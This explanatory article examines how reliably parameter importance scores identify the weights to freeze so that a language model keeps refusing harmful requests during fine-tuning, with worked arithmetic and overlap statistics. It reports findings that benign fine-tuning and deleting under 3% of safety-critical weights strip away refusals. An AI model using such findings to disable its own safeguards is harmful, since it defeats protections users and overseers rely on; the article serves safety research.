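# How stable are the parameter importance scores used to protect model behaviour during fine-tuning?

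## How freezing important weights is meant to preserve behaviour

A parameter importance score estimates how much a particular behaviour of a neural network depends on one part of it. The older use of these scores is to shrink models by deleting the lowest-scoring parts. Researchers now also use them to preserve a language model's behaviour, such as refusing to help with a robbery, while training the model on something new. They hold the parts that score highest for that behaviour fixed and train the rest. Whether this works depends partly on whether the same parts score highest each time someone computes the scores.

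### What fine-tuning does to old behaviour

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Most of them are stored in matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the output of one stage of the network to produce the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text in the training data. The gradient of the loss for a given weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 2. Raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002, so a training step lowers the weight instead. It subtracts the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. Training repeats this for every weight over many batches of examples.

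Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the loss covers only the new examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning as fine-tuning on examples that contain no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. The loss therefore does not penalise an update that happens to damage the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes chat models comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models, and tested each on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of requests the model complied with, often called the attack success rate, rose by at least 10 percentage points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with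 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after 200 training steps on general or coding instructions. The same amount of training on maths word problems or medical questions left it at 1.4% or below. Those runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's existing weights. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights on the instruction data, compliance reached 54% to 84%.

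The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged after fine-tuning. It separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly at the end of the request in all 138 models. The link between that distinction and refusal had weakened. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the more general point that performance can drop without a loss of knowledge, and that brief training on a few old examples can sometimes reverse the drop.

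Fine-tuning can also damage a model's skills. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained all 7 billion weights of a chat model on text in one of five languages rare in its original training data, among them Hausa and Nepali. Its score on a coding test fell from 0.445 to between 0.128 and 0.287, depending on the language. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught a smaller model 150 made-up facts at a learning rate chosen to make retention difficult. The model's worst score on three multiple-choice tests fell from 0.577 to 0.263, where guessing earns about 0.25. This loss is usually called catastrophic forgetting, and the field of continual learning studies how to train one network on a sequence of tasks without it.

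### From calibration examples to a list of frozen weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, set out a procedure for refusal that several later studies test or adapt. (They call a single weight a "neuron", a word that elsewhere usually means a whole row or column of a weight matrix.)

The procedure starts with a calibration set, which contains examples of the behaviour. Wei and colleagues built theirs by giving Llama-2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench collection and recording its refusals. A refusal can enter the set whole or cut down to its opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", and they prepared both versions.

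Next, every weight gets a score. One common score multiplies the weight by its gradient on the calibration examples. Another, the Wanda score, multiplies the weight's size by the size of the inputs it receives and needs no gradient. Both estimate how much would change if that weight were set to zero. Scoring does not change the weights.

The next step is to apply a cut-off to the scores. Wei and colleagues select the top q percent within each row of each matrix. A row holds the weights that produce one output number, so every output gets the same share of selected weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the cut-off as one per matrix. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, rank all the model's weights together. In ordinary models,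 they found many of the highest-scoring weights in the middle layers, so a single global list will protect those layers heavily and leave others almost free to change.

The selected weights are called a safety region in the literature. Many of them also matter for ordinary tasks, because a model has to understand a request before it can decline it. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest for refusal, the model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore added an optional step that scores the weights again on harmless instructions and removes the top p percent from the safety list. For example, in a row of 4,096 weights, a 5% cut-off selects 205. If 80 of those also rank in the top 5% for harmless instructions, 125 remain. With this step, deleting under 3% of all weights made the model comply with nearly every harmful request,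 while its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5.

When the aim is to freeze weights, subtraction makes the shared weights trainable again. The new task can then use them, but updates to them can also harm refusal.

The last step is the freeze itself. The list becomes a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry b for each weight, and the training rule that Yamaguchi and colleagues use is

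new weight = old weight − learning rate × b × gradient.

A weight is frozen where b is 0 and trains as usual where b is 1. The weight of 0.5 from the earlier example stays at 0.5 if frozen and moves to 0.498 if trained. A frozen weight still takes part in every computation the model performs.

The frozen weights are those that rank high for the old behaviour, except any that the subtraction removed. Fine-tuning changes the rest, and their number varies greatly.

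| Study | Examples for scoring | What gets ranked | Frozen in the experiments | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Refusals of harmful instructions | Single weights | About 10% to 67% of weights, in separate runs | The rest |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 500 samples of the model's own instruction data | Whole columns | Half the columns of each matrix | The other half, plus the input and output layers |
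| Aguilar | 12 short English prompts | Single feed-forward weights | 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix, plus all attention weights | The rest |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful prompts with the model's own answers | Single weights | About 90% of weights | The lowest-scoring 10% |

Qi and colleagues describe freezing a small set of critical weights, for example the top 1%, and training the rest. In their protection experiments, however, they train only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. Because this freezes the other 90%, success is little evidence of whether freezing only the small set would have been enough. They do compare it with training a random 10%, which controls for the number of weights trained.

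Such a list can also be used to repair weights after fine-tuning instead of freezing them. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) deals with companies that let customers upload data and fine-tune a model they cannot inspect. Its method does not change the fine-tuning, but repairs the safety-critical weights afterwards with replacements from a reference model.

### Pruning uses the other end of the ranking

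Pruning methods compute importance scores in the same way as freezing methods, but they set the lowest-scoring weights to zero to make the model smaller. Switching from one use to the other requires little change. For example, Aguilar took two published pruning scores, froze the weights that scored highest and trained the rest.

Much of the evidence on whether rankings are stable comes from pruning, and it bears mostly on the bottom. Picture a matrix with a million weights. Two rankings could agree exactly on the lowest 500,000, and so delete the same half of the matrix, while the 10,000 weights in the top 1% of one ranking have no member in common with the top 1% of the other. The reverse is possible too. Scores near the bottom may lie so close together that a few new examples reshuffle them, while a small number of very large scores stay on top whatever the data. An experiment that deletes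 low-ranked weights cannot distinguish these cases, and a mask for freezing depends on the difference. (The experiments of Qi and colleagues are an exception, because a rule that trains only the lowest tenth depends on the bottom of the list, as pruning does.)

An importance score can also be more reliable at one end of its ranking than at the other. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons (here, whole rows) of Llama-3.1-8B by their importance for general language ability, deleted either the lowest or the highest 30%, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Integrated gradients, a scoring method that adds up gradients along a path of inputs, was better at identifying rows the model could spare. Deleting its lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of 98, against 830 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit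 for an output backwards through the network. But relevance propagation was better at identifying the rows the model most needed. Deleting its highest-ranked rows did about six times as much damage, by the same measure, as deleting the top rows from integrated gradients. A developer who used pruning results to choose a score for protecting weights would therefore have chosen the worse of these two, at least for this model and this kind of damage.

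### What can change the ranking

The most obvious source of change in importance scores is the calibration data. Refusing requests about fraud may depend on somewhat different weights than refusing requests about drugs, and two public collections of harmful prompts differ in wording as well as topic.

Importance scores depend partly on chance, even when the data source stays the same. Li and colleagues compute them from 128 examples at a time, and Aguilar from 12, so the random seed that picks the examples affects every weight's average score. Using more examples should make the average more stable. The seed of the fine-tuning run separately affects how the model behaves. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three seeds and found that harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, between otherwise identical runs. A mask that lowers compliance by a few points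 in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

The scoring method matters because each score rests on a different assumption about what will happen to the weights. Qi and colleagues object that multiplying a gradient by the weight assumes that fine-tuning moves large weights further than small ones. They change both parts of the score, replacing the weight's size with a measure of spread and the loss with a safety rating from a second model.

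Most methods compute the mask once, on the original model, and keep it until training ends. But as the trainable weights change, so do the gradients and inputs that the scores depend on. Aguilar notes that the ranking can change during fine-tuning even while the selected weights stay fixed. Because of this importance drift, a mask that was accurate at the start of training can be out of date by the end.

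### A reproducible ranking and a working freeze

All four of these bear on whether a second attempt would find the same weights. Whether freezing those weights preserves the behaviour is a separate question. For safety regions, Li and colleagues distinguish "convergent identifiability", which means that different safety datasets lead to the same region, from "reliability", which means that constraining or altering the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests. They observe that most earlier work had tested reliability to some extent but not convergence.

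An importance ranking can be highly reproducible and still fail to identify which weights a model needs. Eswar and colleagues computed a row-level version of the Wanda score from 8 text samples and again from 128. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.9998 (1 is a perfect match). Yet deleting the 30% of rows ranked lowest raised perplexity to about 360,000, so those rows were not dispensable. Part of the score is the size of the weights, which doesn't depend on the text samples, and that alone would make the score stable.

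Different lists may also work equally well. In chat models, Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients and relevance propagation chose largely different rows, and that deleting either set made the model refuse more. This suggests that refusal depends on several partly interchangeable sets of weights. If so, an unstable ranking is less of a problem, since two masks with little in common might both protect the behaviour. However, freezing one set is also less reliable as protection, because fine-tuning can still change the others.

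Li and colleagues define "reliability" to cover deleting, rescaling and freezing weights, but these interventions provide different kinds of evidence. If a model stops refusing when a set of weights is deleted, it needed those weights to refuse. Freezing works only if keeping the weights fixed is enough to preserve the behaviour, whatever changes in the rest of the network. Wei and colleagues got a clear result from deletion and a mostly negative one from freezing, with the same kind of score on the same model.

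One reason for the gap is that a frozen weight's contribution still depends on its input. A weight of 0.5 that receives an input of 2 contributes 1.0 to the next stage. If training changes earlier weights so that the input falls to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.1. Aguilar points out that language models are especially vulnerable to this because their layers all read from and write to one shared running sum. A mask could therefore be correct and perfectly reproducible and still fail to preserve the behaviour. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point about whole layers: finding where a model computes a behaviour does not show that the behaviour can be protected there.

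Instability still matters in practice. A developer who freezes the weights in a mask computed from 128 refusals wants to protect refusals of requests outside that set. If another 128 refusals would have produced a largely different mask, a good test result applies only to the mask that was tested, and any new mask has to be tested separately.

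## What gradient-times-weight scores measure

The gradient-times-weight score estimates how much the loss would change if one weight were set to zero while every other weight stayed the same. Fine-tuning moves many weights by small amounts and rarely brings one to zero. The weights that affect the loss most under these small changes can differ from those that affect it most when set to zero.

### The effect of deleting one weight

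One could measure the effect of deletion directly, by setting a weight to zero, running the calibration examples again and comparing the losses. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would take 7 billion reruns. A Taylor expansion avoids them by predicting the loss near the current weights from its slope and curvature there. If a weight w changes by an amount d, then

change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²

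where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. Deletion takes the weight from w to zero, so d = −w. Substituting this gives the expression in *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) for a single weight:

change in loss from deletion ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

The gradient-times-weight score is abs(g × w), the absolute value of the first term. The weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 from the previous section has a score of 1.0. Based on the first term alone, deleting that weight would lower the loss by 1.0. If the curvature were 8, the second term would be +1.0 and deletion would leave the loss unchanged, but the score would still be 1.0 because it leaves out the second term.

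The main attraction of the first term is that it takes little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients of all the weights at once. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) left out the curvature term largely because of the computation it requires. In their tests, a curvature-based score took 30 times as long to compute, although they note that a better implementation could reduce the extra time to 50%.

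### From handwritten digits to refusals

The curvature-based score came first. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla set out to shrink a network that read handwritten zip codes using 2,578 adjustable weights. They used the same expansion but dropped the gradient term and kept the curvature term, which gives each weight a score of ½ × h × w².

They could drop the gradient because they scored the weights after training. Training moves each weight against its average gradient, so it settles where that average is zero. Individual examples still pull on the weight at that point, but their pulls cancel out. (For large models this is only roughly true, since training usually stops short of an exact minimum.)

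Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) brought back the gradient term in *SNIP*. They pruned networks before training, when the weights still have random starting values and the average gradient need not be near zero. Their derivation multiplies each weight w by a switch c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. They then treat c as a continuous number and calculate how fast the loss changes with c at c = 1. By the chain rule, that rate is g × w, the same quantity as in the Taylor expansion. They average it over a batch of 100 or 128 images, then take the absolute value.

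Slightly turning down the switch that multiplies a weight shrinks the weight by a percentage. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr warn against confusing the effect of this change with the ordinary gradient, which measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to the weight. The distinction matters much more for fine-tuning than for pruning, where it is a technical detail.

Wei and colleagues applied the score to a model that had finished training. Their loss for each example is the negative log probability that the model assigns to a recorded refusal, given the harmful request. The gradient therefore measures how each weight affects the probability of that particular wording. A weight could score highly because it affects how the model phrases a refusal, even if it has little effect on whether the model refuses.

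In a trained model, averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value would let opposite pulls cancel. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average:

score = mean(abs(g × w))

Here mean(...) is the average over the calibration examples. The idea comes from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), which scored attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. That paper describes the absolute value as crucial for stopping large positive and negative contributions from cancelling.

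Another reason to expect cancellation in Wei and colleagues' calibration set is that the model generated the refusals itself. When responses are sampled at random from a model's own probabilities, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero whatever the weights are, because making one response more likely must make others less likely. The calibration set does not exactly meet this condition, because it contains only refusals.

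### What remains after cancellation

Molchanov and colleagues showed in 2016 that taking the absolute value of g × w preserves information about how much it varies between examples. If g × w follows a bell curve centred on zero across examples, its average is zero, but its average absolute value is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. In a trained model, the per-example score therefore mainly measures how much a weight's influence varies from one example to the next.

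This affects how stable the score should be. Under the same assumption, a per-example score would typically vary by about 7% from one sample of 128 independent examples to another. The signed average, abs(mean(g × w)), would vary by about 75%, because most of what remains after cancellation is sampling noise. Whether a 7% variation is enough to reorder the weights depends on how close their scores are.

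The signed average is nevertheless common. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) derives a curvature score by treating the gradient term as approximately zero, then describes a second score, often used in practice, that consists of the gradient term alone. Some evidence suggests that cancellation is a problem. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) summed signed contributions across all the weights in a group. For large groups, the sum had a very low correlation with the actual effect of removing the group, which they attribute to average gradients tending to zero.

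Taking the absolute value first also changes what the score estimates. Removing a weight may make one refusal more likely and another less likely, leaving the average loss almost unchanged. The per-example score counts both changes, which seems right for someone who wants to preserve behaviour, since the model now responds differently to both requests. However, a high-scoring weight does not necessarily support refusal, because deleting it could make every refusal in the set more likely.

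*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much the loss can rise when a set of attention heads is removed. The limit is the sum of the heads' per-example scores plus a curvature term. If the curvature term is small, removing low-scoring heads cannot raise the loss much. Removing high-scoring heads may raise it a lot or not at all, because an upper limit does not guarantee a minimum increase. The mathematical case for using such scores is therefore stronger for pruning than for choosing what to freeze.

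### Other formulas

Most of the other scores also combine a sensitivity with a change to the weight. They differ in the size of the change they imply and in the quantity on which they measure its effect.

| Score | Formula for one weight | Implied change to the weight | Effect measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ × h × w² | Deletion | Average loss |
| Signed average | abs(mean(g × w)) | Deletion | Average loss |
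| Per-example gradient-times-weight | mean(abs(g × w)) | Deletion | Loss on each example |
| Wanda | abs(w) × norm of its inputs | Deletion | Output of the weight's own row |
| Plain gradient | abs(mean(g)) | Same small step for all weights | Average loss |
| Fisher | mean(g²) | Same small step for all weights | Loss on each example, squared |
| Expected Safety Impact | abs(σ × gradient of S) | A step of size σ | Safety rating S from a judge model |

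The Wanda score needs no gradient because it measures a weight's effect only on the output of the weight's own row. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the weight adds w × input to that output, and deleting the weight removes exactly this amount. The score is the absolute value of w times the input norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of 3 and 4 on two tokens has an input norm of 5 and a score of 2.5. When scoring refusals, Wei and colleagues count only the tokens in the response. The score gives the exact size of the change in the row's output, but it doesn't measure whether later layers use that output.

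On a single token, Wanda and gradient-times-weight put the weights of a row in the same order. As *DADP* (2026) explains, the chain rule makes the gradient of a weight equal to its input multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the row's output. On one token, that sensitivity is the same for every weight in the row, so it doesn't affect their order. Over a longer response the two orders can differ, because the gradient counts some tokens more heavily than others and their contributions can cancel, whereas Wanda adds up squared inputs.

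The Fisher score, mean(g²), leaves out the size of the weight. If a weight moves by a small amount d, the loss on each example changes by about g × d, and the average squared change is d² × mean(g²). The Fisher score therefore ranks weights by how much an equal small step in each would change the loss on individual examples. Multiplying it by w² gives the average square of g × w. Molchanov and colleagues use this relation to connect their 2019 pruning score, a squared version of gradient-times-weight, to Fisher information. When a model fits its data well, the Fisher score also approximates the curvature h. The Optimal Brain Damage score is then about half the average square of g × w, so the two scores should often rank weights similarly, even though they start from different terms of the expansion.

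In their Expected Safety Impact score, Qi and colleagues replace both the loss and the size of the weight. They replace the loss with S, the average probability that a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, assigns to the responses being safe. S is closer to the behaviour of interest than the probability of one recorded refusal is. Because a response consists of discrete tokens and no gradient can pass through the choice of a token, they substitute a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, which varies smoothly with the model's weights.

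Qi and colleagues replace the weight's size with a standard deviation, σ, as an estimate of how far fine-tuning will move the weight. They compute σ from a single saved copy of the model, in which each weight has only one value, so σ must be calculated over a group of weights. They do not specify which group. If it is a whole matrix, σ is the same for every weight in it, so the ranking within that matrix depends only on the gradient, and σ affects only how weights in different matrices compare.

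Gradient-times-weight scores can also be computed without calibration data. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) describes a score called SynFlow, which makes all the weights positive, feeds the network an input of ones and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to that weight. The resulting ranking does not depend on the choice of calibration set, but it also cannot identify the weights for refusal, because the calculation uses no examples of refusal.

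### Three weights in three different orders

A small example shows how much the results of these formulas can differ. Weight A is 2.0, with gradients of +0.10 and −0.10 on two calibration examples. Weight B is 0.1, with a gradient of 0.9 on both. Weight C is 0.5, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.1.

For A, the product of gradient and weight is +0.20 on one example and −0.20 on the other. Its average size is 0.20, but its signed average is zero. For B, the product is 0.09 on both examples. For C, the product is 0.15 on one and 0.05 on the other, which average 0.10.

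| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example gradient-times-weight | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | A, C, B |
| Signed average | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | C, B, A |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.05 | B, C, A |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | B, C, A |

A developer who could freeze only one of the three would choose A, C or B depending on the formula, even with the same model and data. A ranks first on the per-example score because its value is large, although its gradient is small on both examples. B ranks last because its value is small, although its gradient is large on both examples.

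### Deletion and small updates

Now suppose fine-tuning raises each weight by 0.001. The loss on each example changes by about the gradient times 0.001. For B, the loss rises by 0.0009 on both examples. For C, it rises by 0.0003 and 0.0001. For A, it rises by 0.0001 on one example and falls by 0.0001 on the other. The change to B raises the loss most, yet the per-example score ranks B last. A mask that can freeze only one weight would freeze A and leave B free to change.

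A weight can realistically move by 0.001 during fine-tuning. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for 100 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002 and then declined. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so steps are roughly similar in length across weights and seldom much longer than the learning rate. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step would travel about 0.001.

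B is unusual in having the same gradient on both examples. In a well-trained model, most weights would look more like A, with gradients that nearly cancel. But the mismatch does not depend on B's gradients being equal. If they were +0.9 and −0.9, a step of 0.001 in B would leave the average loss unchanged and still move the loss on each example nine times as far as the same step in A.

Gradient-times-weight would give the right order if fine-tuning changed every weight by the same percentage. A 1% change moves A by 0.02, C by 0.005 and B by 0.001. The average size of the resulting change in loss is 0.002 for A, 0.001 for C and 0.0009 for B, so the order is A, C, B. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr distinguish this kind of percentage change from adding a fixed amount, and Qi and colleagues object to assuming it. Their objection is sound when the optimiser moves large and small weights by similar amounts,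 and the Fisher score then more closely matches the damage an update could do.

Even the Fisher score covers only half of the problem, because the direction and length of each step depend on the new task. Under ordinary gradient descent, one training step changes the old loss by approximately

−learning rate × sum over all weights of (old-task gradient × new-task gradient)

If the new task's gradient for B is zero, B does not move, so freezing it has no effect, however important B is for refusal. If the new-task and refusal gradients for B have the same sign, the update improves refusal, and freezing B prevents that improvement. Scores computed from refusals alone contain no information about the new-task gradient.

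The score can include the new task if it is computed after training. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the SNIP formula but replaces the weight with the change that fine-tuning made to it, so the product estimates the effect of undoing that change. Undoing the change matches what happened to each weight much better than deleting the weight does. But this method requires a completed fine-tuning run, so it is more useful for deciding which changes to keep than for deciding in advance what to freeze.

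Researchers used deletion scores to study training before anyone applied them to refusals. *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used a pruning score from Molchanov and colleagues (2016) to study why translation models forget. In *FreezeNet*, Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2020) used SNIP scores to decide which weights to freeze. They wanted to learn a task by training only the few weights with the most influence on it, so they trained the highest-scoring weights and froze the lowest. If a weight scores highly for both refusal and a new task, a developer would therefore want both to freeze it and to train it.

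### Curvature and interactions

First-order scores ignore curvature, which matters much more for deletion than for a small step. Suppose the curvature for A is 0.1. Deleting A changes it by 2.0, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, as large as the gradient term. For a step of 0.001, the curvature term is 0.00000005, which is 2,000 times smaller than the gradient term. So the gradient gives a precise estimate of the effect of a small update, but the gradient-times-weight score, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of deletion, may be inaccurate.

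The approximation can still work well for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) report a correlation above 93% between their Taylor-based scores and a reliable estimate of the true effect of removing parts of a network. The parts were whole filters in image classifiers, though, rather than single weights in a language model.

Interactions between weights are harder to handle. When two weights change together, the expansion gains a term that depends on both changes, so a full account needs one curvature value for every pair of weights. That meant 6.5 million values for the small network Le Cun and colleagues used, and would mean about 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion weights. They therefore assumed that the effects of deleting individual weights add up. This held in their network until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted,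 partly because of the interactions they had left out. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the pairwise terms and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

Gradient-times-weight can give a weight a score of zero even when deleting it would raise the loss. Suppose two interchangeable weights, u and v, are both 0.5, and the loss is (u + v − 1)². The loss and both gradients are zero, so both weights score zero. But deleting either one raises the loss to 0.25, and deleting both raises it to 1.0, twice the sum of the separate effects.

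Pruning methods can partly correct for this by removing weights in stages. Molchanov and colleagues found that a filter's contribution changes as others are removed, and they usually removed only about 2% of the filters before scoring the rest again. Wei and colleagues delete weights one block of layers at a time and recompute each block's outputs before starting the next. A developer who computes a mask once, before fine-tuning, makes no such correction, although fine-tuning can move billions of weights together. In the example with u and v, freezing u at 0.5 does not keep the loss at zero, because the loss depends on the sum and v can still change.

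## How to measure whether two rankings agree

A developer who scores the same weights twice, with different examples or formulas, gets two ranked lists and, after applying the cut-off, two masks. The developer can compare either the full lists or the masks, and the same two scorings can look nearly identical by one comparison and half different by the other.

### Overlap between two masks

The usual measure for masks is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. In a matrix of a million weights, a 1% mask contains 10,000 weights. If two such masks share 5,000 weights, 15,000 are in at least one, and the IoU is 0.33.

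So masks that are half the same have an IoU of only a third. If two masks of size k share r weights, their IoU is J = r / (2k − r), and solving for r / k gives

shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

An IoU of 0.5 therefore means that each mask contains 67% of the other, and an IoU of 0.29 means 45%. When the masks differ in size, as they can after a developer removes the weights that matter for ordinary tasks from them, the formula gives the shared weights as a fraction of the average mask size.

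Random masks also overlap by chance. To test whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would predict, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* that two independent random sets, which include each item with probabilities p and q respectively, have an expected IoU of pq / (p + q − pq). For two 1% masks, this is 0.005. For ten random masks, the expected IoU is the probability that a weight is in all ten divided by the probability that it is in at least one.

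| Share of weights in each mask | IoU of two random masks | IoU of ten random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | practically zero |
| 10% | 0.05 | practically zero |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.35 |

An IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the masks. If two masks each freeze 90% of the weights, as in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, chance alone would produce an IoU of about 0.8. The same IoU would indicate strong agreement if each mask covered only 1% of the weights.

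Two masks can overlap significantly more than chance while sharing very few weights, though. By the formula Chung and colleagues give for random variation, the IoU of two random 1% masks on a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has a standard deviation of about 0.0001. An IoU of 0.0055 would then be almost four standard deviations above chance, although the masks share only 1.1% of their weights. Many scores also include the size of the weight, so two masks can overlap far more than chance without having anything to do with refusal. A mask computed from harmless text is therefore a stricter baseline than a random mask.

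### Overlap among many masks

For n masks, the IoU is the number of weights in all of them divided by the number in at least one. Adding a mask can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, or leave either unchanged, so the IoU never rises.

The intersection over union (IoU) of a whole set of masks can fall towards zero as more masks are added, even when agreement between pairs is steady. If each mask consists of the same 6,000 weights plus 4,000 that no other mask contains, any two masks have an IoU of 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43. Five masks together have an IoU of 0.23, ten have 0.13 and twenty have 0.07, although the shared weights still make up 60% of every mask.

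This matters for reading a result such as the ten-set IoU of 0.29 that Li and colleagues report for safety regions made of the top 1% of weights. On its own, the number does not determine how large the common core is, but counting gives limits. Let c be the core as a fraction of one mask. Outside the core, the n masks have n(1 − c) places to fill, in units of one mask. A weight outside the core belongs to at least one mask and at most n − 1, since a weight in all n would be in the core. The number of different weights outside the core is therefore between n(1 − c) / (n − 1) and n(1 − c). Adding c gives the size of the union, and J is c divided by the union. Solving for c gives

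nJ / (n − 1 + J) ≤ c ≤ nJ / (1 + (n − 1)J)

With two masks, both limits equal 2J / (1 + J), which is the earlier conversion. With ten masks and J = 0.29, the core is between 31% and 80% of each mask. The union is c / J times the size of one mask, so it is at most n / (1 + (n − 1)J) times that size, or 2.8 times in this example.

The core, meaning the weights common to all ten masks, is largest when every weight outside it belongs to only one mask. If each mask has 10,000 weights, the core would then contain about 8,000 and each mask would have about 2,000 of its own. The core is smallest when every weight outside it is missing from only one mask. It would then contain only about 3,100 weights, even though any two masks would share 92% of their weights.

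The same counting gives a minimum for the average pairwise IoU. If a weight belongs to m of the ten masks, each of those masks shares it with m − 1 of the other nine. Pairs overlap least when the weights outside the core belong to three or four masks each. With m = 4, the core is about 5,050 weights, and each mask shares on average a third of its other 4,950 with another mask. That makes about 6,700 shared weights out of 10,000 per mask, or a pairwise IoU of 0.50. So a ten-set IoU of 0.29 implies an average pairwise IoU of at least about 0.50, which looks much less alarming.

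A single unusual mask can also produce a low ten-set IoU. If nine masks are identical and the tenth shares 45% of its weights with them, the IoU is 0.29. Distinguishing this case from general disagreement requires the IoU of every pair.

### Stability indices

Statisticians met the same problem in feature selection, which picks the most useful variables from a dataset, for example the genes that best predict a disease. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that corrects for chance. If two sets of k items, chosen from N, have r in common, random choice would give k² / N common items on average, and

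index = (r − k² / N) / (k − k² / N)

Kuncheva's index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random sets of any size. For masks, it equals (s − p) / (1 − p), where s is the fraction of each mask's weights that the other also selects and p is the fraction of all weights that each mask selects. Two masks that share half their weights score 0.49 if each selects 1% of all weights, but 0 if each selects 50%. For more than two sets, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs, so adding sets does not automatically lower it.

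Another correction, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls "Jaccard lift", divides the observed IoU by the chance IoU. The maximum lift depends on the size of the sets, so lifts at different cut-offs are hard to compare. Two identical masks have a lift of 199 if they each cover 1% of the parameters, but only 3 if they each cover 50%.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 published measures against five properties that they considered desirable. None had all five, and the one that IoU lacked was correction for chance. Their own measure starts from how often each item gets selected. If a weight is in a fraction f of M masks, the variance of its selection is

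M / (M − 1) × f × (1 − f)

One measure of agreement between masks uses the variance in whether each weight is selected. This variance is zero for a weight that is in every mask or in none, and largest for one that is in half of them. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the average variance over all weights to p(1 − p), the variance that random selection would give, where p is the average fraction of weights in a mask. When all the masks have the same size, it equals Kuncheva's index, but it also works for masks of different sizes and takes much less computation when there are many masks.

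Nogueira and colleagues treat the index as an estimate from a limited number of masks and derive a confidence interval for it. They show that it equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far several doctors agree on a diagnosis, and borrow a scale from that field on which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and above 0.75 are excellent. By the counting above, ten 1% masks with an IoU of 0.29 have an index of at least about 0.67. The thresholds are conventions, and no one derived them from what a mask needs to protect refusals. Even so, a reader would probably think better of the masks after seeing 0.67 on this scale than after seeing an IoU of 0.29.

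In an experiment that Kuncheva describes as exploratory, averaging the ranks over ten runs usually gave a better classifier than the best single run if the index was 0.5 or more, and a worse one if it was lower. This pattern held in eight of the ten datasets tested.

### A high correlation can hide a different top

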